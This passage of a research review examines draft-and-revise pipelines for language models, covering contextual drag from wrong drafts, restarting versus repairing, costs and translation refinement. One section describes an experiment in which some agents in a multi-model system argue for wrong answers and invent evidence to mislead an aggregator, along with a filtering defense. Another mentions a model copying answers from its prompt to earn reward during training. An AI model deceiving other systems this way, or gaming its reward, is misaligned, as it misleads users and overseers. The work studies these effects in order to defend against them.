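The design can't confirm that, because the null-draft condition both adds the placeholder and replaces "solve this problem" with instructions to review a solution and return an improved one. No condition uses the review instructions without a draft, or the placeholder with the direct instruction. Ning and colleagues also tried a plainer placeholder that didn't contain the required function name. Accuracy hardly changed (86.4% and 85.1%), so the name doesn't explain the improvement, but the wording or the code shape still could.

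There is a more basic problem. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench*, a public leaderboard, lists scores for the same four models answering directly:

| Model | Direct answer, Ning and colleagues | Null draft, Ning and colleagues | Direct answer, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1 | 87.0 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1 | 86.0 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 52.2 | 61.4 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.2 | 26.5 | 26.4 |

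Both strong refiners' null-draft scores are within half a point of the scores Vals AI measured with no draft. Vals AI used hidden tests, while Ning and colleagues used the problems' public tests, which should if anything be easier to pass. Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark* lists an even higher score for Gemini 3 Flash, 90.8% with reasoning turned on.

So the direct condition probably went wrong somehow, and the scaffold effect is mostly the refiner returning to its normal performance. Answering directly, GPT-5-mini failed on 214 of the 533 problems that the weaker Flash Lite had solved with the same prompt, but with a null draft it solved 514 of the 533. The cause could be unusable output or too little reasoning before the answer. Ning and colleagues left temperature, reasoning effort and output length at the providers' defaults, and these settings can affect scores a lot. LLMBase's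 *GPT-5 mini (medium)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis' data, lists that model at only 69.2% on LiveCodeBench at medium effort. That would explain some of GPT-5-mini's low score, though not Gemini's.

The multiple-choice results don't have this problem. Google's *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* reports 90.4% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 89.9% in the experiment. The effect of draft content on programming also holds, because the revision and null-draft conditions use the same prompt and differ only in the draft. But the experiment doesn't show that a two-step pipeline beats a well-run direct call on these problems. Anyone who repeats it should first check the direct condition against a published score, then add a condition with the review wording and no draft.

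### Strong drafts and weak refiners

Ning and colleagues also swapped the roles within each pair, so that the stronger model drafted and the weaker one revised.

| Questions | Weak refiner | Strong draft alone | Revision | Direct answer | Null draft | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Flash Lite | 77.3 | 72.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | +14.6 (p < 0.001) |
| GPQA | GPT-4o-mini | 89.9 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 30.8 | +26.8 (p < 0.001) |
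| HLE | Flash Lite | 18.0 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 13.5 | +2.9 (p = 0.18) |
| HLE | GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 22.0 | 11.1 | 10.0 | +12.0 (p < 0.001) |
| LiveCodeBench | Flash Lite | 59.5 | 64.6 | 52.2 | 61.4 | +3.2 (p = 0.027) |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o-mini | 43.7 | 51.6 | 28.2 | 26.5 | +25.1 (p < 0.001) |

Good drafts help weak refiners. Five of the six content effects are significant, and the exception is HLE with GPT-5-mini as the drafter, where only 18% of the drafts were correct.

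But on multiple choice, the weak refiner always lowered the accuracy of the draft it received. On GPQA, Gemini's drafts had 178 right answers, and GPT-4o-mini's revisions had 114. In such a pipeline, it would be better to send the user the strong model's draft unrevised. Revision did better on programming, where the score rose from 43.7% to 51.6%, but those strong drafts came from the suspect direct prompt, and 51.6% is far below what Vals AI got from Gemini alone.

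Review by a weaker model can improve a stronger model's answers if the gap between the two is small. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, having Qwen3-8B review Qwen3-32B's maths answers raised the score 0.6 points above Qwen3-32B alone. Having Qwen2.5-7B review Qwen3-4B's knowledge answers raised the score by 2.0 points.

### Starting again instead of patching

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) used a simpler version of the direct-answer control in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*. They gave GPT-4 a hundred graph-coloring problems, which require coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. GPT-4 solved 16 on the first try. It solved about 40 when a program checked each coloring and GPT-4 had up to fifteen further attempts. Listing every mistake worked no better than telling GPT-4 only that the answer was wrong.

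Stechly and colleagues then drew fifteen independent answers to each problem, without feedback, and had the program pick out any correct one. This also solved 40 problems, so the extra attempts explained the gain, and the corrections added no detectable benefit. GPT-4 did act on the feedback, changing 94% of the connections the program named as errors, but it was just as likely to change connections that the program wrongly named as errors.

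Current small models can do worse when they see their failed attempt than when they start again from the task alone. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks, with tests deciding when to stop. In one condition, the model got only the original task again. In another, it also saw its failed program and a note that it was wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 74.9% of the tasks when it got only the task and 68.8% when it also saw the failed program. For the 3-billion version, the scores were 77.8% and 70.9%, and at 7 billion the gap shrank to an insignificant 1.8 points.

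Adding the test output brought no significant improvement over the bare note. A third to two-thirds of the retries that followed a failed program were near-copies of it. Compared with not retrying, repair with test output gained the smallest model 12.2 points, while blind retries gained it 18.3. Repair would therefore look like a success if blind retries had not also been tested.

A model can also learn when to give up. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, began by cutting wrong solutions off partway and having the model continue from there. For most of them, the first 20% of the text was already enough to make success significantly less likely than starting afresh on the same problem. They then trained models to choose between finishing an answer and restarting:

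1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program cuts each one at a random point up to 80% of the way through.
2. From each cut, the model writes eight continuations. Each ends in an answer or in a decision to restart.
3. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0.
4. A restart earns the estimated chance that starting again would succeed.

With at most $R$ restarts, that last reward is

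$$P(\text{right}) \cdot \frac{1 - P(\text{restart})^R}{1 - P(\text{restart})}$$

The program estimates both probabilities from continuations of the other seven beginnings. The fraction accounts for fresh attempts that end in another restart. If fresh attempts are right 40% of the time and restart 30% of the time, and the limit is five, the reward is 0.57. The model then does best by continuing only when its chance of finishing correctly is above 57%.

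Restarts rose from 0.5% to over 30% of attempts. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy on maths and science was 2.7 to 5.8 points higher than with DAPO, a standard method that rewards only right answers, for the same amount of training. But a model that restarts also writes more text per question. When Wang, Xu and colleagues counted every restart as a sample and took a majority vote, their method was more accurate only beyond 64 samples. With few samples it could do worse, because restarts used up attempts that might have produced an answer. The experiment also concerns a model's own half-finished reasoning, and nobody has shown that the same training teaches a refiner when to discard another model's draft.

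Newer models differ in whether they do better by restarting or by continuing an attempt. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) compared the two policies by counting how many solved trials each lost relative to the better option. Always restarting lost fewer for Muse Spark 1.2 (0.57 against 9.74) and GPT-5.5 (1.19 against 2.10). Always continuing lost fewer for GPT-5.4 (3.14 against 3.62) and Claude Opus 4.8 (2.24 against 3.14). *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) likewise found that the choice between repairing a program and sampling a new one depends on the model, so a builder has to test both.

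### What the draft costs

Take a builder with 1,000 programming problems who can use either of Ning and colleagues' pipelines or send the problems straight to its refiner. Vals AI lists the average number of tokens each model used per problem and the price per million output tokens:

| Model | Tokens per problem | Output price per million | Cost of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 11,330 | $1.50 | $17.0 |
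| GPT-5-mini | 6,260 | $2.00 | $12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 894 | $0.60 | $0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17,370 | $3.00 | $52.1 |

Ning and colleagues don't report token counts, so I assume that a refiner writes as many tokens when it revises as when it answers directly, and that each draft adds 1,000 tokens to its prompt. I ignore the few tokens in the problem itself.

| Refiner | Direct: cost | Direct: accuracy (Vals AI) | Draft and revision: cost | Draft and revision: accuracy (Ning and colleagues) |
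|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | $12.5 | 86.6% | $29.8 | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $52.1 | 85.6% | $53.1 | 78.1% |

In the first pipeline, Flash Lite costs less per token than the refiner but uses nearly twice as many tokens, so the draft alone costs more than a direct answer from the refiner. In the second pipeline, the draft costs almost nothing and would pay for itself if it shortened Gemini's output by 2%, but the pipeline would still solve about 75 fewer problems per thousand.

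The accuracies come from different test setups, so the gaps are approximate. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, a free placeholder beat both drafters, with 87.0% and 86.0%, so the builder should drop the drafter on either set of numbers. This holds even though using their own direct scores (61.1% and 43.1%) would make both pipelines look like good value.

Drafts have even less room to help newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* page lists the model as deprecated and recommends GPT-6.1 Terra for most new work of the same kind. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard listed Gemini 4 Argon at 96.5% in November 2026, at 9.5 cents a question. At that accuracy, a draft could help the model on only about 7 of the 198 questions, and could mislead it on the more than 190 it already answers correctly.

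GPT-5-mini's revision of Flash Lite's drafts on GPQA is the only case here that might justify further testing. Revision scored three points higher than the direct answer, gaining 17 questions and losing 11. An 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size would require about 1,200 questions.

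## Testing the refiner with noisy drafts

When every draft is right, a refiner that copies its draft scores as well as one that checks every line. Wrong drafts separate the two, so a builder who wants to know how a refiner uses drafts should give it some bad ones on purpose. These are the scores to expect from four ways of working:

| What the refiner does | Accuracy with correct drafts | Accuracy with wrong drafts |
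|---|---|---|
| Copies the draft | Near 100% | Near 0% |
| Ignores the draft and re-solves | Same as direct answer | Same as direct answer |
| Keeps right drafts and re-solves after wrong ones | Near 100% | Same as direct answer |
| Keeps right drafts and learns from wrong ones | Near 100% | Above direct answer |

A refiner that ignores drafts and one that checks them get the same score on wrong drafts, so the test also needs correct drafts. Real refiners do some of both, and their scores fall in between.

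### Real errors and inserted errors

A builder can collect wrong drafts from a weak model or make them by corrupting correct ones. With an inserted error, the builder knows where the mistake is and can keep the rest of the draft the same, but the error has to carry through to the final answer. If someone changes 168 to 156 in a correct solution to the bakery problem and leaves "8 bags" at the end, the refiner can notice the inconsistency without checking the multiplication.

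Real errors are a better guide than inserted ones to how the pipeline will perform, because they are the mistakes its drafter makes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into reasoning and trained models to recognize and correct them, but performance did not improve significantly even on simple tasks. The models handled their own errors much less well than the inserted ones, even when the inserted errors covered the kinds of mistakes they made. That experiment was about training, but it is a reason to doubt that a refiner that scores well on inserted errors will also do well on real ones. A builder can use real errors for the main score and inserted ones to find which kinds of mistake the refiner misses.

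The test should also present the draft to the refiner the way the pipeline does. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often correct an error in someone else's text but miss the same error in their own output. The paper calls this gap the blind spot, and it averaged 64.5%, across fourteen open models according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). A refiner normally receives the draft as someone else's work, so planting the error in its own half-written answer would make it look worse at correcting errors than it is.

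### A procedure

1. Choose questions that the refiner gets right only some of the time, and for which you have both right and wrong drafts. Every question can then appear in every condition.
2. Have the refiner answer each question directly, several times.
3. Run the pipeline's own prompt with a null draft.
4. Run it with a correct draft and then with a wrong one.
5. If the refiner merges drafts, keep their number fixed and vary how many are wrong, from none to all. Shuffle them each time.
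6. Repeat the runs with wrong drafts, but label those drafts as wrong.
7. Whenever the final answer is wrong, record whether it matches the draft's answer.

The null draft shows how much the review prompt changes the score by itself. If labeling the draft as wrong in step 6 brings accuracy back to the direct level, the refiner was failing to find the error. If accuracy stays low, the draft affects the answer even when it is labeled as wrong. Step 7 separates copying from distraction, though on a four-choice question some answers will match the draft's by chance.

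### Contextual drag

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind at Princeton, without the null draft. They tested eleven models on eight tasks: the AIME and HMMT maths competitions of 2024 and 2025, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Redux, a code-reasoning test called CRUXEval-I, and a number puzzle called the Game of 24. Because of the cost, they ran GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on the maths competitions.

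For each task, the drafts came from the three open models with the best direct scores. Cheng and colleagues then kept only moderately hard questions, for which those three models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. This left 13 of the 30 problems on AIME25 and 132 of the 198 questions on GPQA.

Each model answered every question 16 times in each condition. With a draft, the prompt told it to check the solution step by step, stop at the first fatal error and give a verdict of correct or incorrect. It then had to write a full solution, and it could reuse sound ideas from the draft. These are the percentages of correct answers on the AIME25 problems:

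| Model | Direct answer | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One wrong draft, labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | n/a |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 | n/a |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 | n/a |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 34.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 17.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 71.4 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.8 | 52.4 | 37.0 | 56.2 |
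| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 | 11.1 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 | 4.3 | 2.9 | n/a |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 | n/a |

One wrong draft lowered every model's score on this task. It also lowered the eight open models' scores by 7 to 30 points on GPQA, 23 to 36 on MMLU-Redux, 6 to 27 on CRUXEval-I and 20 to 43 on the Game of 24. The main exception was HMMT24, where two of the weaker models did slightly better with a wrong draft. Cheng and colleagues call this anchoring on a wrong draft *contextual drag*. Weak drafts had a similar effect on the programming problems in Ning and colleagues' experiment.

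The evidence is weaker for the strongest models. GPT-5's drop on AIME25 was 12 answers out of 208. On the other three competitions, one wrong draft changed its score by −0.6, +1.2 and −6.3 points. The two Gemini models have identical AIME25 scores in all three conditions, which may be a copying error in the paper. The questions were also too easy for them, since both got 99.4% of the HMMT25 subset right without a draft. Cheng and colleagues chose questions that were hard for the models that wrote the drafts, but a test of a leading 2026 model needs questions that are hard for the refiner.

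GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 51.9% to 18.8% with one wrong draft, but most of that loss seems to come from the prompt's instruction to check the draft. When the researchers removed the instruction and kept the draft, the model scored 46.6%. Removing it also recovered more than half the loss on the other three competitions and a third of the loss on GPQA.

The instruction affected other models differently. Nemotron-32B scored about the same on AIME25 with and without it (61.5% and 62.5%), and scored ten points lower on GPQA without it. The drag in the Nemotron and Qwen models therefore doesn't depend on one particular wording. But a builder can't assume that "check the draft first" is harmless. Running the same prompt with a null draft would have measured the instruction's effect directly.

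### How a wrong draft shapes the answer

In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four whole numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with each number used once. The game suits this question because every solution is a small tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branches. Tree edit distance, a standard measure, is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into another.

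Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the draft is (3 + 5) × (4 − 2) = 16. A refiner that makes one edit, changing the minus to a plus, gets (3 + 5) × (4 + 2) = 48, which is still wrong. The correct solution, 2 × (3 + 4 + 5) = 24, has a different structure and takes more edits to reach.

Cheng and colleagues measured how far each wrong draft was from the answers models gave with and without seeing it. Answers were consistently closer to the draft when the model had seen it, and the same was true with two drafts. Models were reusing part of the draft's approach, even when they didn't repeat its answer. Their accuracy also fell. We would expect some closeness even if the drafts did no harm, because the prompt allowed models to reuse sound ideas, and a solution close to a wrong draft can be right.

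Labelling the draft as wrong didn't remove the effect. The prompt contained repeated warnings, in capitals, that the draft's answer was incorrect, and an instruction not to copy it. In the AIME25 table, the label raised the Nemotron and Qwen models' scores, but all stayed below their direct scores. GPT-OSS-20B's score hardly changed, and GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with this accurate label than without it. In the Game of 24, answers were still closer to the draft.

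On MMLU-Redux, by contrast, five of six models beat their direct scores by 4 to 13 points when given the label. A simpler explanation than learning from mistakes is that the label rules out one option on a multiple-choice question. A builder can test for learning by using questions with open answers, or by telling the model in the direct condition that the same option is wrong.

Some models did well when they found the error themselves. When Nemotron-7B correctly judged a draft wrong, it scored 83.1% on AIME25, compared with 67.8% when it answered directly. GPT-OSS-20B scored 43.3% under the same condition, still below its direct score of 51.9%. As Cheng and colleagues point out, this comparison favors the drafts because it includes only the successful checks. A model that spots the error in a solution has probably understood the problem and might have solved it without the draft.

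The drag can build up when a model revises its own answer repeatedly. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy declined over the rounds, while a majority vote over independent answers improved. The single-draft results also imply a decline. On AIME25, GPT-OSS-20B scored 18.75% with a wrong draft and 73.56% with a correct one, which gives a correction rate of 0.19 and a corruption rate of 0.26. Under the formula for repeated passes, accuracy falls from 51.9% to 47.2% after one round and 44.6% after two, and levels off at 41.5%. This forecast is rough because the single drafts came from other models. The researchers also chose one of the worst-affected models for the repeated-revision experiment, so other models may not decline.

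### Cleaning the draft and training the refiner

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a draft before the model uses it. In the first, the model rewrites the draft to fix its mistakes, then solves the problem with the rewritten version in the prompt. In the second, filtering, it takes three steps:

1. The model writes a general strategy for the problem without seeing the draft.
2. It reads the draft and keeps only the steps that are correct and useful for that strategy.
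3. It solves the problem with what is left.

The scores below are averages over six open models, each starting with one wrong draft. None of the prompts for the final solution included a request for an explicit check.

| Questions | Direct answer | Wrong draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT25 | 59.2 | 48.6 | 59.3 | 57.5 |
| GPQA | 54.8 | 28.9 | 36.0 | 54.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 63.7 | 25.1 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
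| CRUXEval-I | 69.1 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Game of 24 | 77.6 | 43.0 | 62.8 | 77.7 |

Rewriting worked well on competition maths and badly on multiple choice. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the wrong draft also affects the rewriting. Filtering brought scores back to about the level of direct answering on three of the five tasks. Deleting every draft would do the same, so filtering is useful only if it also preserves the benefit of correct drafts. This test couldn't measure that because it used only wrong ones. Both methods at least double the computation needed for an answer.

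Builders who can train the refiner can also teach it to start again whenever it finds an error in the draft. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to do this, using 40,000 examples with correct drafts and 40,000 with wrong ones. Each example included a correct verdict on its draft. The verdict was followed by the draft's answer if the draft was correct, and otherwise by a solution that the model had written without seeing any draft.

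| Questions | Direct answer, before training | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after | Correct draft, before | Correct draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME25 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| HMMT24 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
| HMMT25 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

Training raised scores when the draft was wrong, by 23 points on AIME24 but only 2 to 7 on the other three competitions. It lowered scores by 22 to 28 points when the draft was correct. On three of the four competitions, the trained model did worse with a correct draft than the original model did with no draft. Whether training helps overall therefore depends on how many drafts are wrong. On AIME24, the trained model does better overall if fewer than about half the drafts are correct, but on AIME25 it does better only if fewer than about 7% are.

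A milder form of training rewarded only correct final answers and did not teach the model to start again. It raised the model's scores by 2 to 5 points when the drafts were wrong.

### How many drafts have to be right

A test with only wrong drafts exaggerates the danger of noisy drafts, because real pipelines also supply correct ones. Cheng and colleagues also gave models one to four drafts, varying how many were correct. Correct drafts generally brought large gains, but models could still do poorly when most drafts were wrong.

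For a pipeline with one draft per question, the break-even point is easy to work out. Let $q$ be the share of drafts that are correct, and let $a$ be the refiner's accuracy in each condition. The pipeline matches the direct answer when

$$q\,a_{\text{correct}} + (1-q)\,a_{\text{wrong}} = a_{\text{direct}}$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{a_{\text{direct}} - a_{\text{wrong}}}{a_{\text{correct}} - a_{\text{wrong}}}$$

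For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME25, before the extra training, this is

$$q = \frac{51.92 - 18.75}{73.56 - 18.75} = 60.5\%$$

Drafts help only if the drafter answers more than 60.5% of these questions correctly. GPT-OSS-20B itself answers 51.9% correctly, so it would lose accuracy by revising its own answers.

A stronger drafter could pass that mark, but the builder might then do better to send its draft straight to the user. Revision improves on the draft only while $q$ is below $p^*$, the accuracy to which repeated passes converge. Here $p^* = a_{\text{wrong}}/(1 - a_{\text{correct}} + a_{\text{wrong}})$, with accuracies written as fractions.

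| Questions | Revision beats the direct answer if the share of correct drafts is above | Revision beats the draft if the share is below |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 61.8% | 39.4% |
| AIME25 | 60.5% | 41.5% |
| HMMT24 | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| HMMT25 | 67.7% | 46.9% |

No share of correct drafts satisfies both conditions on any of these competitions. A weak drafter would pull GPT-OSS-20B below its direct score, and with a strong drafter, GPT-OSS-20B would make too many correct drafts wrong. In general, a useful range of shares exists only when the refiner's direct accuracy is below $p^*$.

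A better prompt could change this. GPT-OSS-20B scored 46.6% on AIME25 when it was given a wrong draft without the instruction to check. If its score with a correct draft stayed at 73.6%, revision would be the best option for any drafter that is right between 20% and 64% of the time. The paper doesn't report a correct-draft score for that prompt, so a builder would have to measure it.

The formula also works only if the correct and wrong drafts are for the same questions. When Gemini 3 Flash revised GPT-4o-mini's GPQA answers, for example, it was right after 95.5% of the correct drafts and 83.3% of the wrong ones. With those figures and Gemini's direct score, the formula gives a break-even share of 54%. But GPT-4o-mini's 66 correct drafts were mostly for easier questions, and Gemini got 64 of those questions right with no draft. The correct drafts gave it no advantage, so adding more of them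 wouldn't have made the pipeline break even.

### Misleading drafts in merging systems

A merger usually has good drafts to compare with the bad ones. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested how much this protects the merger from the bad ones. They built a Mixture-of-Agents system with two layers of three models and a final aggregator, and made some of the six models argue for wrong answers.

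One test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The six models had the passage, and the honest ones also had the correct answer. The aggregator had only the question and the arguments from the second layer. A *promoter* received a wrong answer as if it were correct and argued for it. An *opposer* also argued against the right answer and could invent evidence. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 aggregators:

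| Misleading models, out of six | Promoters, 8B aggregator | Promoters, 405B aggregator | Opposers, 8B aggregator | Opposers, 405B aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 92.4 | 97.6 | 71.8 | 91.8 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 83.8 | 23.0 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 39.9 | 68.0 | 12.7 | 34.3 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 27.7 | 4.4 | 8.4 |

With neither the passage nor any arguments, the small aggregator scored 32.7% and the large one 45.9%. Three opposers were enough to push both below those scores. This is a harsh test, because an aggregator without the passage can't check the arguments against it. The result supports giving a refiner the source text, but the test doesn't measure how often ordinary drafters, which make mistakes without trying to persuade anyone, would lower scores this much.

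Removing a bad draft can be better than keeping it, even if the draft contains information that the others lack. In another version, each of the three models in a layer had a different part of the passage. One opposer in the second layer cut the accuracy of a Mixtral aggregator from 92.8% to 44.3%. Leaving out the opposer's argument raised accuracy by 45 points, although the aggregator then had no second-layer argument based on the opposer's part of the passage.

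On AlpacaEval 2.0, the aggregator could use its own knowledge, and the damage was smaller. Llama-3.1-70B won 38.1% of comparisons alone and 48.3% with six honest models. Its score fell to 43.8% when one of the three models in the second layer was misleading, 38.1% when two were, and 24.7% when all three were. Two misleading models therefore canceled the whole benefit of merging. Larger aggregators scored higher but lost about as much to a misleading model.

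Wolf and colleagues also tested defenses. The most practical one converts each draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning, sorts the drafts into two groups by similarity, and discards the smaller group. This raised accuracy from 44% to 82% in the test with the divided passage, and on AlpacaEval it removed the loss caused by a single misleading model. The defense needs no extra call to the aggregator, but it relies on most of the drafts being good. If only one of three drafts is right, it will probably discard that draft, and recovering such answers is one of the main reasons to merge drafts instead of voting.

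### Wrong drafts as training material

Noisy drafts can also go into a model's training. In Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, the stronger model is Mathstral-7B and the drafter is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is smaller but has had more training in maths. The method works like this:

1. The drafter writes 32 solutions to each of about 8,800 maths problems, and a program picks a wrong one for each problem.
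2. The program shuffles these drafts so that every problem gets a wrong draft written for a different problem.
3. Mathstral reads the problem and the unrelated draft, with a warning that the draft may contain errors, and writes 16 solutions.
4. Each solution earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the successful solutions more likely.

During testing, Mathstral receives "N/A" instead of a draft, so the experiment measures whether the training improves its direct answers, not whether it refines better. The training drafts were either right or wrong and written for either the same problem or a different one, and Deng compared all four combinations. Scores are percentages on MATH-500, averaged over ten seeds (repeats with different random settings).

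| Training | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| No drafts | 70.8 |
| Correct draft of the same problem | Peaked at 57.2, then fell to about 36 |
| Wrong draft of the same problem | 70.4 |
| Correct draft of a different problem | 69.0 |
| Wrong draft of a different problem | 72.0 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training without drafts, and unrelated wrong drafts added 1.2 points. This gain is small but seems real, because it was between 1.0 and 2.4 points at all five late stages of training that Deng checked.

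The collapse after training on correct drafts of the same problem is more useful to someone building a refiner. Mathstral learned to copy the answer from the prompt, which earned the reward during training but didn't work in the test, where there was no answer to copy. A refiner trained mainly on correct drafts could fail the same way. With wrong drafts of the same problem, Deng thinks the model stayed too close to the draft and made small edits until the answer came out right. It couldn't do this with an unrelated draft. That explanation fits the scores, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

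Deng also reports larger gains on AIME 2025 and 2026. After training with drafts, the model solved 72.6% and 71.7% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 66.9% and 61.6% after training without drafts. On AIME 2024, training without drafts did better (73.0% against 68.3%). The gains are weak evidence of better reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Deng examined 239 correct answers from the AIME tests and found that 96.7% rested on invalid reasoning. The experiment covers only one pair of models and one subject, so a builder has little reason yet to train on unrelated wrong drafts.

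## Correction or polish: what refiners change in long texts

The correction and corruption rates depend on scoring every answer as right or wrong. That doesn't work for a long report, which can reach the right conclusion but contain a wrong date and a clumsy summary. If a refiner rewrites the summary but doesn't fix the date, the report's overall grade will probably go up, and the builder may wrongly conclude that the second pass corrects errors.

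Machine translation researchers have a well-developed way of keeping content and wording apart, since the source text settles what a translation should mean.

### Scoring meaning and wording separately

Their usual method is error annotation under a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator highlights each error in a translation and gives it a category and a severity. The version in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) has five main categories: accuracy (whether the meaning matches the source), fluency (such as grammar and punctuation), terminology, style, and locale (such as date formats). The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error.

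Researchers can then total each kind of error separately. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), for example, uses one total for adequacy (faithfulness to the source) and another for fluency.

Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, count a minor error as 1, a major one as 3 and a critical one as 5. If $w_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th error, a document of $|D|$ tokens scores

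$$s = \max\left(0,\; 100 - 1000 \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i}{|D|}\right)$$

Suppose a 500-token passage has one major mistranslation and three minor style errors. The errors weigh 6 in total, so the passage scores 88. A refiner that fixes the three style errors but keeps the mistranslation raises the score to 94. If we count only accuracy errors, the passage scores 94 both before and after.

The weights determine how far polish can make up for lost meaning. With these weights, fixing four misplaced commas more than offsets one new major mistranslation, but it would take more than fifty commas with the 2021 weights.

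### What professional translators found

Tan and most of the other researchers worked at Amazon. They had nine models translate literary texts from English into six languages and from Japanese into Chinese. Each model then revised its own translation for up to four rounds. The researchers compared five strategies:

- **General:** improve the translation overall.
- **Error-specific:** fix only accuracy errors, or only fluency errors.
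- **Evaluate, then refine:** list the errors first, then revise.
- **Monolingual:** rewrite the translation without seeing the source.
- **Step by step:** research, draft, refine and proofread in separate calls.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't one of the nine, scored the results. Professional translators also scored four of the models, covering their first translations and three of the strategies. They read more than a million translated words and didn't know which system had written what. These are their scores for the general strategy:

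| Model | Overall, before | Overall, change | Accuracy, change | Fluency, change | Style and terminology, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.1 | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.8 | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.6 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.8 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

For three of the four models, the overall score rose but accuracy fell, even though accuracy had plenty of room to improve. DeepSeek-V3's first translations lost 54.4 points overall, 27.1 of them for accuracy, and on balance refinement recovered none of those 27.1 points. The overall score can therefore rise by almost eight points without any gain in accuracy. The falls in accuracy are small and the scores come without margins of error, so they don't show that refinement damages meaning.

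The general strategy still had the best overall score for all four models. The step-by-step strategy scored worst, 1.5 to 7.2 points below the first translations.

The professionals attributed most of DeepSeek-V3's gain to style and terminology, but in the scores from the judge model, Claude, most of it came from fluency (+2.6, against +1.2 for style and terminology). This may only reflect different ways of classifying awkward phrases, which can count as either. Both sets of ratings showed that accuracy had barely changed.

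In a second test, professionals compared DeepSeek-V3's first translation with its fourth revision, in passages of 200 to 300 words. The table shows how often they preferred the revision, leaving out ties:

| | English to German | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 14 of 27 | 37 of 40 |
| Fluency | 32 of 33 | 46 of 47 |
| Style and terminology | 25 of 28 | 42 of 44 |

Across both languages, the revisions won 76% of the accuracy preferences, but they won clearly in Spanish and only about half the time in German. Refinement may have corrected more meaning errors in Spanish. Better fluency could also have made the Spanish revisions seem more accurate, but the German revisions won just as clearly on fluency without a similar advantage in accuracy. Builders who work in several languages should therefore check the results for each one separately.

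### How much refiners rewrite

Tan and colleagues also varied how much text the model translated or revised at once. Translating a whole document of about 2,000 words at once usually worked better than translating it in pieces. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 85.7 with whole documents and 80.5 with segments, which are mostly single sentences.

Refining whole documents worked less well, because many models returned the text almost unchanged. GPT-4o altered about 1% of the words when it refined a whole document and 18% to 22% when it refined one segment at a time. Tan and colleagues recommend translating the whole document and then refining it segment by segment, which gave the best result for five of the nine models in Claude's scores. GPT-OSS-120B gained more from refining whole documents (8.1 points at best, against 5.8), but it also rewrote about a fifth of the text when doing so, which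 was unusual.

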